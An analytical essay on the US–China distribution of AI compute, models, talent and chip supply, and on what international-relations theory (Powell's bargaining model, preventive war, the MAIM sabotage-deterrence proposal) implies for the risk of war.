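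Companies that build frontier models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of compute use in December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide. DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million, so it may well have used more than OpenAI. Assuming chips take three months to install, the five together used about 38 per cent of the compute then in operation. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other companies' products.

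OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute will probably rise. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch's newsletter offers a deliberately naive projection in which the two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and both keep growing at OpenAI's pace. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. They would reach the limits of what anyone can build before then, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

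A secret government cluster would be hard to identify in these records. If an agency bought Nvidia chips through a contractor, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would count them in the world total but put them under "Other", along with smaller cloud companies. That group holds roughly a fifth of all AI compute, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, so it could include a secret programme with more compute than OpenAI, though such a programme would be hard to power and staff unnoticed. Chips that a state designed and made for itself in secret would not appear in the data at all.

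Military use is just as hard to see. An army can rent capacity in an ordinary commercial cloud, and a data centre that ranks videos one week could analyse satellite images the next. Epoch's records list who owns a chip but not what it is used for, so they show how much compute a state might mobilise but not how much its armed forces have now.

### Models and the gap in months

American and Chinese developers account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, according to a chart by Poleg with data to August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American developers. The strongest Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

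On Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, the best American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's figure of 2.7 per cent for this gap, but percentages mean little on such a scale. With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 56 per cent of votes between the two. DeepSeek-R1 had trailed by only 5 points in February 2025, so the gap has fluctuated since then rather than steadily closed.

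Arena voters mostly judge everyday answers, so their ratings may hide differences in the abilities that matter most to armies. A joint American and British assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, found it well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

Heffernan also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the United States leads by about six and a half months overall. The same analysis gives American developers 16 times as much training compute. That sounds far too large an advantage for such a short lead, but the frontier moves so fast that a follower soon reaches the point where the leader recently stood:

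lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly growth)

The institute calculates that a 16-fold gap would by itself mean a lag of about 13 months, which implies growth of about 13 times a year from larger training runs and better methods combined. That rate is plausible, since Epoch puts the growth of training compute in the largest runs at four to five times a year, which leaves a factor of about three for better methods. At the combined rate, the fivefold gap in the older country figures would correspond to a lag of seven or eight months, and the newer sevenfold gap to about nine. The institute estimates that distillation then cuts the lag roughly in half.

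The formula assumes that followers learn the better methods as soon as the leaders do. Much of the knowledge does spread. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly through careful selection of its training data. If leading developers became better at keeping secrets, the lag would grow even with no change in compute. The lag would also grow if progress slowed. With growth of three times a year, a fivefold gap would mean a lag of almost 18 months.

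A country can be slightly behind in model quality but far behind in the number of copies it can run. One that is six months behind might have a good model but only enough chips to run a fifth as many copies as the leader. The shortage would make little difference to an analyst asking a single question, but a large one to a cyber campaign that needed a million AI agents at once.

Open-weight models reduce the lag for everyone else. Abecassis and colleagues reported in late 2025 that these models were generally more than six months behind the best closed ones, but only about three months behind in certain capabilities. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest, and their models often rank first by volume of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. Their revenue is much smaller than this popularity suggests. Epoch estimates that China's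 six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Use of good models is therefore spreading, but the money to train the next ones is still largely American.

### Talent

The talent figures are much weaker. Abecassis and colleagues write that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. A French researcher at Google in California would count among the 87, so in principle all 100 could work in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues use the figure to show how many researchers other countries might try to attract home.

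A count by place of work, by contrast, puts China and the United States well ahead of other countries. The count comes from an analysis by The Economist of papers at the NeurIPS conference, relayed in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. It misses people who build frontier systems without publishing, and companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods out of papers. Neither figure shows whether talent is becoming more or less concentrated.

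Meta's experience suggests that a small group of researchers can matter as much as a very large stock of chips. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but it struggled to reach the frontier, which Abecassis and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of leading researchers. Mark Zuckerberg responded by offering researchers enormous pay. But Meta also used many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, so its case doesn't show how much talent alone matters.

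### The chip supply chain

Production of advanced chips is more concentrated than ownership. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so the HHI for this step is close to 1. Chip design is less concentrated, with an HHI of a little over 0.4. Stanford HAI credits Nvidia with more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's chips supply about 20 per cent. Nvidia's dominance may be weakening. Google's partner Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, when normal industry growth would have been about 25 per cent. A shift from Nvidia to Google would not change the concentration by country, because both companies are American.

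TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Heffernan notes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML does not ship these to China. He cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 per cent of the chips made with the most advanced process at SMIC, China's main chip foundry, work properly, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. China's CXMT has begun making a recent type, but only on a small scale.

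China is relying less on American chips, though this has not raised its share of world compute. Nvidia's sales there fell by 44 per cent in a year, leaving it with 34 per cent of the market in the first half of 2026, while Huawei reached 28 per cent. But Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Europe 2031, by contrast, assumes that China's share of world compute, measured in electrical power, will rise from 11 to about 15 per cent by 2031.

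A country's place in the supply chain also depends on whether activities are counted by company headquarters or by where they happen. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and finds that Swiss companies are active in nine of them, although only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one element by headquarters and four by territory. Neither link proves that a government controls the activity. The most important factories for advanced chips are in Taiwan, which neither Washington nor Beijing governs. A war there would hurt both countries, but not equally. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

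## Theory: does unequal power keep the peace?

Whether America's large lead over China in AI compute makes war less likely depends on how governments act when one is much stronger than another.

### Equality or superiority

Balance-of-power theorists, such as Hans Morgenthau, Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer, hold that rough equality keeps the peace. They assume that a government will ask for as much as it thinks it can get, so it has to moderate its demands when it faces an equal but not when it faces a much weaker state. Arnold Wolfers applied this even to well-meaning states, arguing that a balance that restrains everyone may be safer in the long run than the dominance of a country that seems peaceful today. Wright thought that a world of only two states would be very unstable unless they were nearly equal or were separated by a frontier that was hard to cross.

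Preponderance theorists argue that unequal power keeps the peace. A weak state that expects to lose would be foolish to go to war, and in A. F. K. Organski's words "the greatly stronger side need not fight at all to get what it wants". They consider equality dangerous because both sides can hope to win. Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when governments disagree about which of them is stronger, and such disagreement is less likely when the gap in power is wide.

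Powell (1996) points out in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* that the two schools emphasise different effects of the same change. When state A grows stronger, state B becomes more willing to accept any given demand. But A knows this, so it demands more. A government that would give up a border province to avoid a war might still fight for its capital. Organski treats the demand as fixed, while balance-of-power theorists focus on how it grows.

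A lot depends on whether a state's demands rise with its strength. Powell discusses a rival model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman in which domestic politics sets each state's demands, whatever the military balance. In that model, war is least likely when power is uneven. The preponderance view is therefore more plausible if a country with a large AI lead would want roughly what it wanted before than if its ambitions would grow.

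### Two powers or many

Another old dispute is about the number of powers. In 1964 Deutsch and Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* that several powers are safer than two. (Singer later helped to devise CON.) Two powers have only one relationship between them, so every dispute sets the same two sides against each other. Five powers have ten relationships, and an opponent on one issue is often an ally on another. Each government also has less attention to give any one rival. One of five equal powers can give each of the others 25 per cent of its attention on average. If an arms race takes at least 30 per cent, say, a government that divides its attention evenly cannot sustain one.

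Kenneth Waltz, by contrast, thought divided attention was dangerous, because a government watching four rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them. Waltz (2000) adds that it is hard to estimate how strong and united a coalition is. His main example of a safe two-power system was the Cold War. Each superpower could respond to a nuclear attack with its own nuclear weapons and was strong enough to control its allies, as when the United States restrained Britain and France after they seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

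Much of this disagreement goes away once we separate two meanings of "bipolar". Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, distinguishes how capabilities are divided from how friendships and hostilities are arranged. Waltz is writing about capabilities. He argues that two states that can defend themselves without help can abandon a reckless ally, so local wars stay small. Deutsch and Singer argue that alignments matter because when nearly every state belongs to one of two hostile camps, few neutrals remain to mediate, and wars become more frequent. If both arguments are right, the safest arrangement has two dominant powers and loose alignments, which Europe was moving toward by the early 1970s. The Second World War was fought under the opposite arrangement, with several great powers in two tight camps.

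AI only partly fits the two-power case. Wayman's definition requires that the two leaders can defend themselves without their allies, and he uses Germany in 1914 to show what can happen otherwise. Germany felt surrounded and had one ally in Europe, so it backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia and ended up in a general war. American AI companies depend on Taiwanese chips, so Washington would find it very hard to abandon Taiwan. Taiwan is under threat and isn't issuing ultimatums as Austria-Hungary did, but a local conflict could similarly draw in a larger power that depends on a smaller partner.

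Counting the poles also requires a cut-off. Lind (2024) notes that scholars often debate the rise and fall of great powers without saying how strong a state must be to count as one. She derives thresholds from an agreed list of the great powers between 1820 and 1990. Nobody could do this for AI yet, because there is no agreed list of past AI powers.

### A single superpower

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) extended the preponderance argument to a world with one superpower. Wohlforth argued that the United States discouraged challengers and also had the means and motive to maintain the security institutions that calm regional rivalries. In his view, weaker states would do better to align with the United States because whichever side it took in a quarrel would almost certainly win. He thought the main danger was that it would disengage.

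In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro accepts much of this for strong states but not for weak ones. He uses "major power" for any state below the superpower that has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. This includes every nuclear-armed state except the United States, so North Korea counts alongside China. Major powers can accommodate the superpower because their survival is not in doubt. Minor powers have no such guarantee, and in a world with one superpower they can't turn to another for protection.

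A minor power on bad terms with the superpower therefore has a reason to arm itself, ideally with nuclear weapons. The superpower then demands that it stop. The minor power would probably lose a war, but giving in would certainly leave it exposed, so it may choose to fight. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore." Monteiro also expects other states to fight when the superpower is busy elsewhere, and cites the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought while the United States was occupied with Kosovo. This is not a strong example, since Pakistan had begun planning the operation years earlier.

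The table below shows the historical record he cites. A "great-power year" is one great power existing for one year, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six. The last row, which is not his, shows his counts of wars divided by the length of each period.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
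| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Such wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The lone superpower was by far the most warlike when war is measured per great power. But wars involving any great power were most common per calendar year when there were several great powers, less common when there was one, and least common when there were two. Four wars are too few to settle much, and Monteiro acknowledges that the period is too short for a proper test.

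In *Article Review 17*, his reply to Monteiro, Wohlforth (2012) calls the first measure a "very convoluted" way of saying Iraq and Afghanistan. He would rather measure the number of people killed, the chance that any given state is at war, or the size of armed forces relative to population. He writes that by all of these measures the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. This does not show that American superiority caused the peace. Many more countries were democracies by then, for instance, and the leading states had nuclear weapons in both the bipolar and unipolar periods.

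Wohlforth also concedes that his original argument was incomplete, because superiority alone does not explain why the other major powers rarely fought each other. He now thinks the superpower must also choose to provide security in the important regions. The two men largely agree that major powers will stay at peace while the United States stays engaged and does not try to overturn the existing order. They disagree about what happens to weak states and how long a superpower will keep to such a policy.

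The implications for AI are less clear. Joshua Shifrinson, in a commentary for the Cato Institute, calls unipolarity "an artifact of the past". A country could also have nearly all the world's frontier AI while several others kept their nuclear weapons. By Monteiro's reasoning, those countries would accommodate it as long as they could still deter it. If its AI began to threaten their deterrents, they would lose the protection that made accommodation safe. They would then have the same reasons to resist that Iraq and North Korea had, and they would have far more weapons.

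### Power and benefits

Powell set out to weigh a stronger state's larger demands against its weaker rival's greater readiness to accept a demand. In his model, two states, A and B, divide territory or other benefits worth 1 in total. A starts with a share q and B with the rest. They take turns proposing a new division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, make a counter-offer, or attack. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and B wins everything with probability 1 − p, so p represents the distribution of power. Each state also loses an amount c if they fight, whoever wins.

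A therefore expects p − c from a war, and prefers war to the existing division only if

p − c > q

Suppose A and B each hold half of the benefits, and war inflicts losses of 0.1 on each side. If A's chance of winning is 0.5, A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, which is less than the 0.5 it already has. The same is true of B. Neither side can gain from war until A's chance of winning rises above 0.6.

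If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, it expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war but holds only 0.5, so it can credibly demand more. B expects 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from war. Both states therefore prefer any deal that gives A between 0.8 and 1.0 to fighting. (At 0.8 A is indifferent, and at 1.0 B is.) This range exists because war destroys 0.2 in total, which the two states can share if they don't fight. If B knows that war would take 0.1 from A, it offers A 0.8 and A accepts. Powell shows that bargaining never ends in war when both sides have full information, however unequal they are.

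Suppose instead that A already holds 0.9 of the benefits. Power is as unequal as before, but neither side has a reason to fight, because A would trade 0.9 for an expected 0.8 and B would trade 0.1 for an expected 0. Equal power can also be dangerous. If A holds 0.9 of the benefits but has only an even chance of winning, B expects 0.4 from war, which is more than the 0.1 it has now.

The risk therefore depends on how far the distribution of benefits differs from the distribution of power. Robert Gilpin had earlier explained the great wars in similar terms. In his account, the winner of such a war sets up an order that suits its strength at the time, and conflict comes when that order no longer matches the relative power of states.

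### Why the bargaining can fail

A gap gives one side a reason to make demands, but those demands lead to war only when there is uncertainty. In the earlier example, A has a 0.9 chance of winning and half of the benefits. B's cost of fighting is still 0.1, but B now believes that A's is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. If A's cost is 0, A will fight rather than accept less than 0.9. If it is 0.2, A will settle for 0.7.

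B can offer A 0.9, which A will accept either way, and keep 0.1. If B offers 0.7 instead, half the time A accepts and B keeps 0.3, and half the time A attacks and B expects 0. B's average is then 0.15, so it makes the lower offer and accepts an even chance of war. Both states know that A would probably win, but B can't find out how little A would accept, because A would claim to be tough whether or not it was. The cost of war can also represent resolve, since a government that cares deeply about the issue behaves like one with a low cost.

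In Powell's own numerical example each side's cost can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Writing d for the gap between p and q, he finds that

probability of war = d − d²

as long as d is no more than 0.5. For larger gaps the probability stays at 0.25. With a gap of 0.4, for example, it is 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.24. The formula gives these probabilities for nine combinations of power and benefits:

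| A's chance of winning | A holds 0.5 | A holds 0.7 | A holds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |

As A gets stronger, war becomes more likely if the benefits are equal (the first column of probabilities), as balance-of-power theorists expect, but less likely if A holds 0.9 of the benefits, as preponderance theorists expect. Superiority is safe only when the stronger state already has most of the benefits. If A held 0.9 of them and B were stronger, the risk of war would be at or near its maximum.

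These probabilities are not forecasts. The ceiling of 0.25 comes from letting costs range from 0 to 1, and a different range would give a different ceiling. But the result that war is least likely when power matches benefits holds for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither state likes to gamble. Some states may like to gamble. Monteiro cites Japan in 1941 and Egypt and Syria in 1973, which found the existing situation unacceptable and so attacked opponents they knew to be stronger.

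In a model by James Fearon, the distribution of power has no effect on the risk of war. One state seizes what it wants, and the other must accept the loss or fight. When the first state is stronger, it seizes more, so the other has more reason to fight but less chance of winning, and the two effects cancel out. Powell accepts this result for sudden seizures and offers his own model for negotiations, in which the status quo holds until both sides agree to change it or one attacks. If states mainly used AI to take what they want without negotiating, Fearon's model might be the better guide.

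### What an AI lead would change

To apply the model to AI, we need to know how far an AI lead moves p, and we can't work that out from a share of compute. Shifrinson argues in *The Long Unipolar Moment* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, that China makes enough good technology that an American technological lead is not clearly decisive. If an AI lead raised A's chance of winning from 0.5 to only 0.55, the lead would give nobody a reason to fight, given the costs used above.

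Nuclear weapons give A far less reason to fight. Suppose war would do each side damage worth 0.8. Even with a 0.9 chance of winning, A would expect only 0.1 from fighting and would prefer to keep its half of the benefits. AI that made A's army better at conventional war would then make little difference. But AI that let A destroy B's nuclear forces in a first strike might cut the damage to A to 0.1, and A would then expect 0.8 from fighting. Between nuclear powers, then, the most dangerous AI lead is one that greatly reduces the damage the leader would suffer in a war. Fearon's doubts about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent are therefore important.

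Peace also depends on whether rivals can see the lead. Suppose costs are again 0.1, but A believes it has a 0.9 chance of winning while B puts A's chance at 0.6. A expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it will not accept less than 0.8. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it will not let A have more than 0.7. No division satisfies both, even though each side knows the other's costs. In general, no deal is possible once the two estimates of p differ by more than the two sides' combined costs, here 0.2.

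This is the path to war that Blainey described. Powell leaves it out by assuming that the two sides agree on the odds, because he wants to show that war can happen even when they do. AI seems likely to produce this kind of disagreement, as Rendall and colleagues warned. Anyone can test a public model, but a secret way into an enemy's networks works only while it stays secret, so its owner can't prove the advantage without risking it. But the more damage a war would do, the more the two sides can disagree and still have deals that both prefer to fighting. If each side's losses from war were 0.8, such deals would exist even if both sides were certain of winning.

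Some benefits shift along with power without any negotiation. If a country's AI companies lead the market, they earn most of the revenue, and its government can tax it. Borders, however, do not move just because one country's models improve. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9, and commerce alone lifts A's share of all benefits from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap between A's chance of winning and its share of benefits is then 0.2 rather than 0.4, and the risk under Powell's formula is 0.16 rather than 0.24. To remove the remaining risk, B would have to concede something it now holds.

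The model implies that sharing the benefits of AI can raise the risk of war. If A keeps its 0.9 chance of winning but gives benefits away until it holds only half, the gap between its power and its benefits grows from zero to 0.4. The danger is that A now has less than it could take by force. A government that shares benefits by choice presumably does not intend to fight to take them back, but a later government might, which is the problem Wolfers saw in relying on a peace-loving hegemon. In Powell's terms, sharing benefits lowers the risk of war only if the leader also shares power, or if the weaker side started with too little for its strength.

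### Where the model stops

Powell calls the restriction to two states the most significant limitation of his model. A two-state model cannot test one balance-of-power argument, that several evenly matched states can form many different coalitions to block any state that tries to dominate. This limitation matters for AI because the countries that supply the leaders also have some power. If the Netherlands and South Korea both sided against A, A would lose access to new lithography machines and most of its high-bandwidth memory, and its chance of winning a long war might fall.

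The model also assumes that a deal does not change either side's chance of winning a later war, as when B gives up a stretch of empty desert. This assumption fits AI poorly, because some of the most valuable concessions are also sources of strength. If B gives up its access to advanced chips, A becomes stronger relative to B and can make a larger demand later. B may therefore fight over chips when it would have given up something of equal value that did not affect the balance of power.

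Finally, power in the model is fixed. A's chance of winning is 0.9 today and will be 0.9 in ten years, so a division that satisfies A now will keep satisfying it. Powell leaves changes in power to other work, though several older theories of war depend on them. If A's AI is still improving faster than B's, B has to consider what A will demand once its chance of winning rises further, and whether A would then keep any promise it makes today.

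## Theory: fast-growing leads, preventive attack and sabotage

A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise that it won't exploit its strength later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) named it as one of two main reasons why rational states fight. (The other is private information, such as the hidden costs in Powell's model.) A rival that cannot trust the promise may consider a preventive attack, which aims to stop the state from becoming stronger.

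### Why a declining state might attack

Suppose A and B divide benefits worth 1 every year. Each has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, but A is growing stronger. The winner would take all the benefits from then on, and both sides would lose 0.1 a year because of the war. Each year's benefits count 0.9 as much as the previous year's, so a steady income of 1 a year is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If B fights now, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4.

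Now suppose A's chance of winning will jump to 0.9 next year. B would then expect 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war, so A would have no reason to leave B anything. The most A can credibly offer for peace is all of this year's benefits, which are worth 1. B fights now because it expects 4 from doing so.

If A's chance will rise only to 0.55, B could still expect 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 a year from a war next year, or 3.5 in total, so A would have to leave B at least that much. That is worth 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.15 today. If B also gets all of this year's benefits, peace can be worth 4.15 to it, slightly more than fighting. Fighting now becomes better for B if A's chance will rise above about 0.57.

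Neither state misjudges anything in these examples. Even when A is about to jump to 0.9, both would gain from a deal that gave B 0.45 a year forever. B would get 4.5 instead of 4, and A 5.5 instead of 4. B attacks because nobody could make A keep the deal after the jump.

| A's chance of winning | Value to B of fighting now | Most that A can credibly offer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 now, 0.9 next year | 4 | 1 | War |
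| 0.5 now, 0.55 next year | 4 | 4.15 | Peace is possible |
| 0.9 in both years | 0 | 1 | Peace is possible |
| 0.1 now, 0.5 next year | 8 | 4.6 | War |

Power is most unequal in the third row, but B has nothing to gain from fighting. In the fourth row, power is becoming equal, and B attacks to keep its lead. The danger of an attack therefore depends on how much the balance of power is about to shift, and the level of concentration is a poor guide to it.

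Speed also matters, because the same total change that caused a war in the first row can happen peacefully if it is spread over several years. If A's chance rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in eight yearly steps of 0.05, A can keep B at peace throughout by giving it 0.85 of the benefits in the first year, 0.80 in the second and so on.

Here too, a high enough cost of war prevents an attack, even when power is about to jump. In the first row, if war cost 0.4 a year instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth only 1 to B, which is no more than A can offer. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. A commitment problem between the United States and China should therefore lead to open war only if one of them expects to lose more than the benefits in dispute, such as its survival as a state. It could more easily lead to less destructive attacks.

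In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) develop a framework of the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, which resembles the last row of the table. One possible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

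### Could a lead grow that fast?

The main reason to expect a sudden shift is that AI may take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do the research without people and each generation helps to build a better one. The American lead of about six months would then matter much more than it does now. At the earlier estimate of 13-fold growth a year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3.6. If automated research raised growth to 1,000-fold a year, the same lead would put it ahead by a factor of 32.

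Many researchers take this kind of acceleration seriously. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

But a better model doesn't immediately improve a state's chance of winning a war. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and then an army has to reorganise itself to use the drones. These delays would spread the military effect of a jump in AI capability over time, making it closer to the eight small steps. Cyberweapons are the most likely exception, because they can run on existing computers.

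Forecasts in the RAND volume also differ widely on timing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Karl Mueller of RAND does not expect it before the 2030s and allows several more years for armies and economies to absorb it. On Mueller's timeline, governments would have time to adjust even if AI research sped up a great deal.

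### Would the lead be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from what they call subnuclear dominance. A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its opponents, perhaps by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. To dominate a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to remove that threat by finding the rival's hidden forces or building a near-perfect missile shield.

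Fearon thinks neither is likely. To disarm a well-prepared opponent, an attacker has to destroy its submarines, launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, without having tested the whole operation. As an illustration, if such an attack took 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 per cent of the time, it would succeed completely only 37 per cent of the time. The defender can make the task harder by using decoys or moving its missile submarines to large inland lakes.

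Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a country facing a perfect system could deliver its weapons some other way. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. A cyberattack on an opponent's command system would probably have only temporary effects, and the opponent could disconnect the most important parts from outside networks.

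If Fearon is right, even an enormous economic lead would give a state little power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

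Fearon's argument depends partly on how quickly each side can act. A government can scatter its bombers in hours but needs years to build submarines, so a very fast AI lead might arrive before some countermeasures are ready. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against current forces, and that the effort to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Even then, he considers a deliberate attack unlikely, because few leaders would think the gain worth the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

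Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. That is a fair point about superintelligence, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or risk to stop a rival from building it. Mueller objects, more practically, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so a government that wrongly expects its deterrent to fail within a year has as much reason to attack as one that is right. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do, though he notes that AI companies have strong incentives to exaggerate when they seek investment.

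### Sabotage as deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for stopping a dangerous lead without a war. They expect states to respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should make such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that they could make it safer by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them.

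The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the saboteur acts before the rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) concludes that MAIM therefore doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack. In the worked example, B could use sabotage to stop A's chance of winning from jumping to 0.9, while losing less than it would in a war.

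MAIM works better when AI is concentrated. Hendrycks and Khoja consider sabotage feasible because frontier developers need huge data centres, which are hard to bury, and depend on a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. A rival would find it much harder to stop a project that could run on ordinary computers at a thousand sites.

**Credibility.** The American AI industry is already too large for a few attacks to stop it. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they say a government might take that risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way,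 just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

The threat might also fail to deter even if rivals believed it. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues argue that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Their argument is weaker for a missile strike, which would also destroy chips and buildings that the state could have used for ordinary business. A more destructive threat therefore deters better, but it is also harder to believe because carrying it out would come closer to war.

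Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Small acts of sabotage would signal alarm and force the rival to spend money on protection instead of research. If the rival continued anyway, its intentions would be clear. They also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily once they understand what superintelligence could do. This answers the charge that MAIM is useless, but it is a weaker claim than the original one, that no state would dare to bid for dominance. It also depends on the rival understanding sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war.

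The threat of retaliation deters a state less when it has less AI to lose. Mueller and two colleagues have observed that a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy its rival's, so a threat to retaliate in kind would not deter it. The United States has more to lose from such an exchange than China does. But Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let the Americans lead and then copy their work, in which case it would rather steal secrets than destroy data centres.

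**Observability.** A state has to know when to attack or sabotage a rival's AI project. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms may not be. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better methods had reduced the computing it needed. Spying on many laboratories at once is difficult, and the target can't easily tell whether a spy wants to monitor its work or steal it.

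False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that a government's intelligence service raises the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the rival is close and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Then there is a 4.5 per cent chance of a correct alarm and a 9.5 per cent chance of a false one, so if the government attacked at every alarm, about two attacks in three would be against a rival that was not close.

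Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their proposal includes inspections to improve it. They are right that rivals would spy on each other and misread what they saw even without MAIM. But a policy of sabotaging projects early gives those mistakes larger consequences, at least until the inspections exist. It is also uncertain whether China would look for the right signs. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to follow American AI closely and to get past its security. But it also notes that influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that today's type of model can lead to superintelligence.

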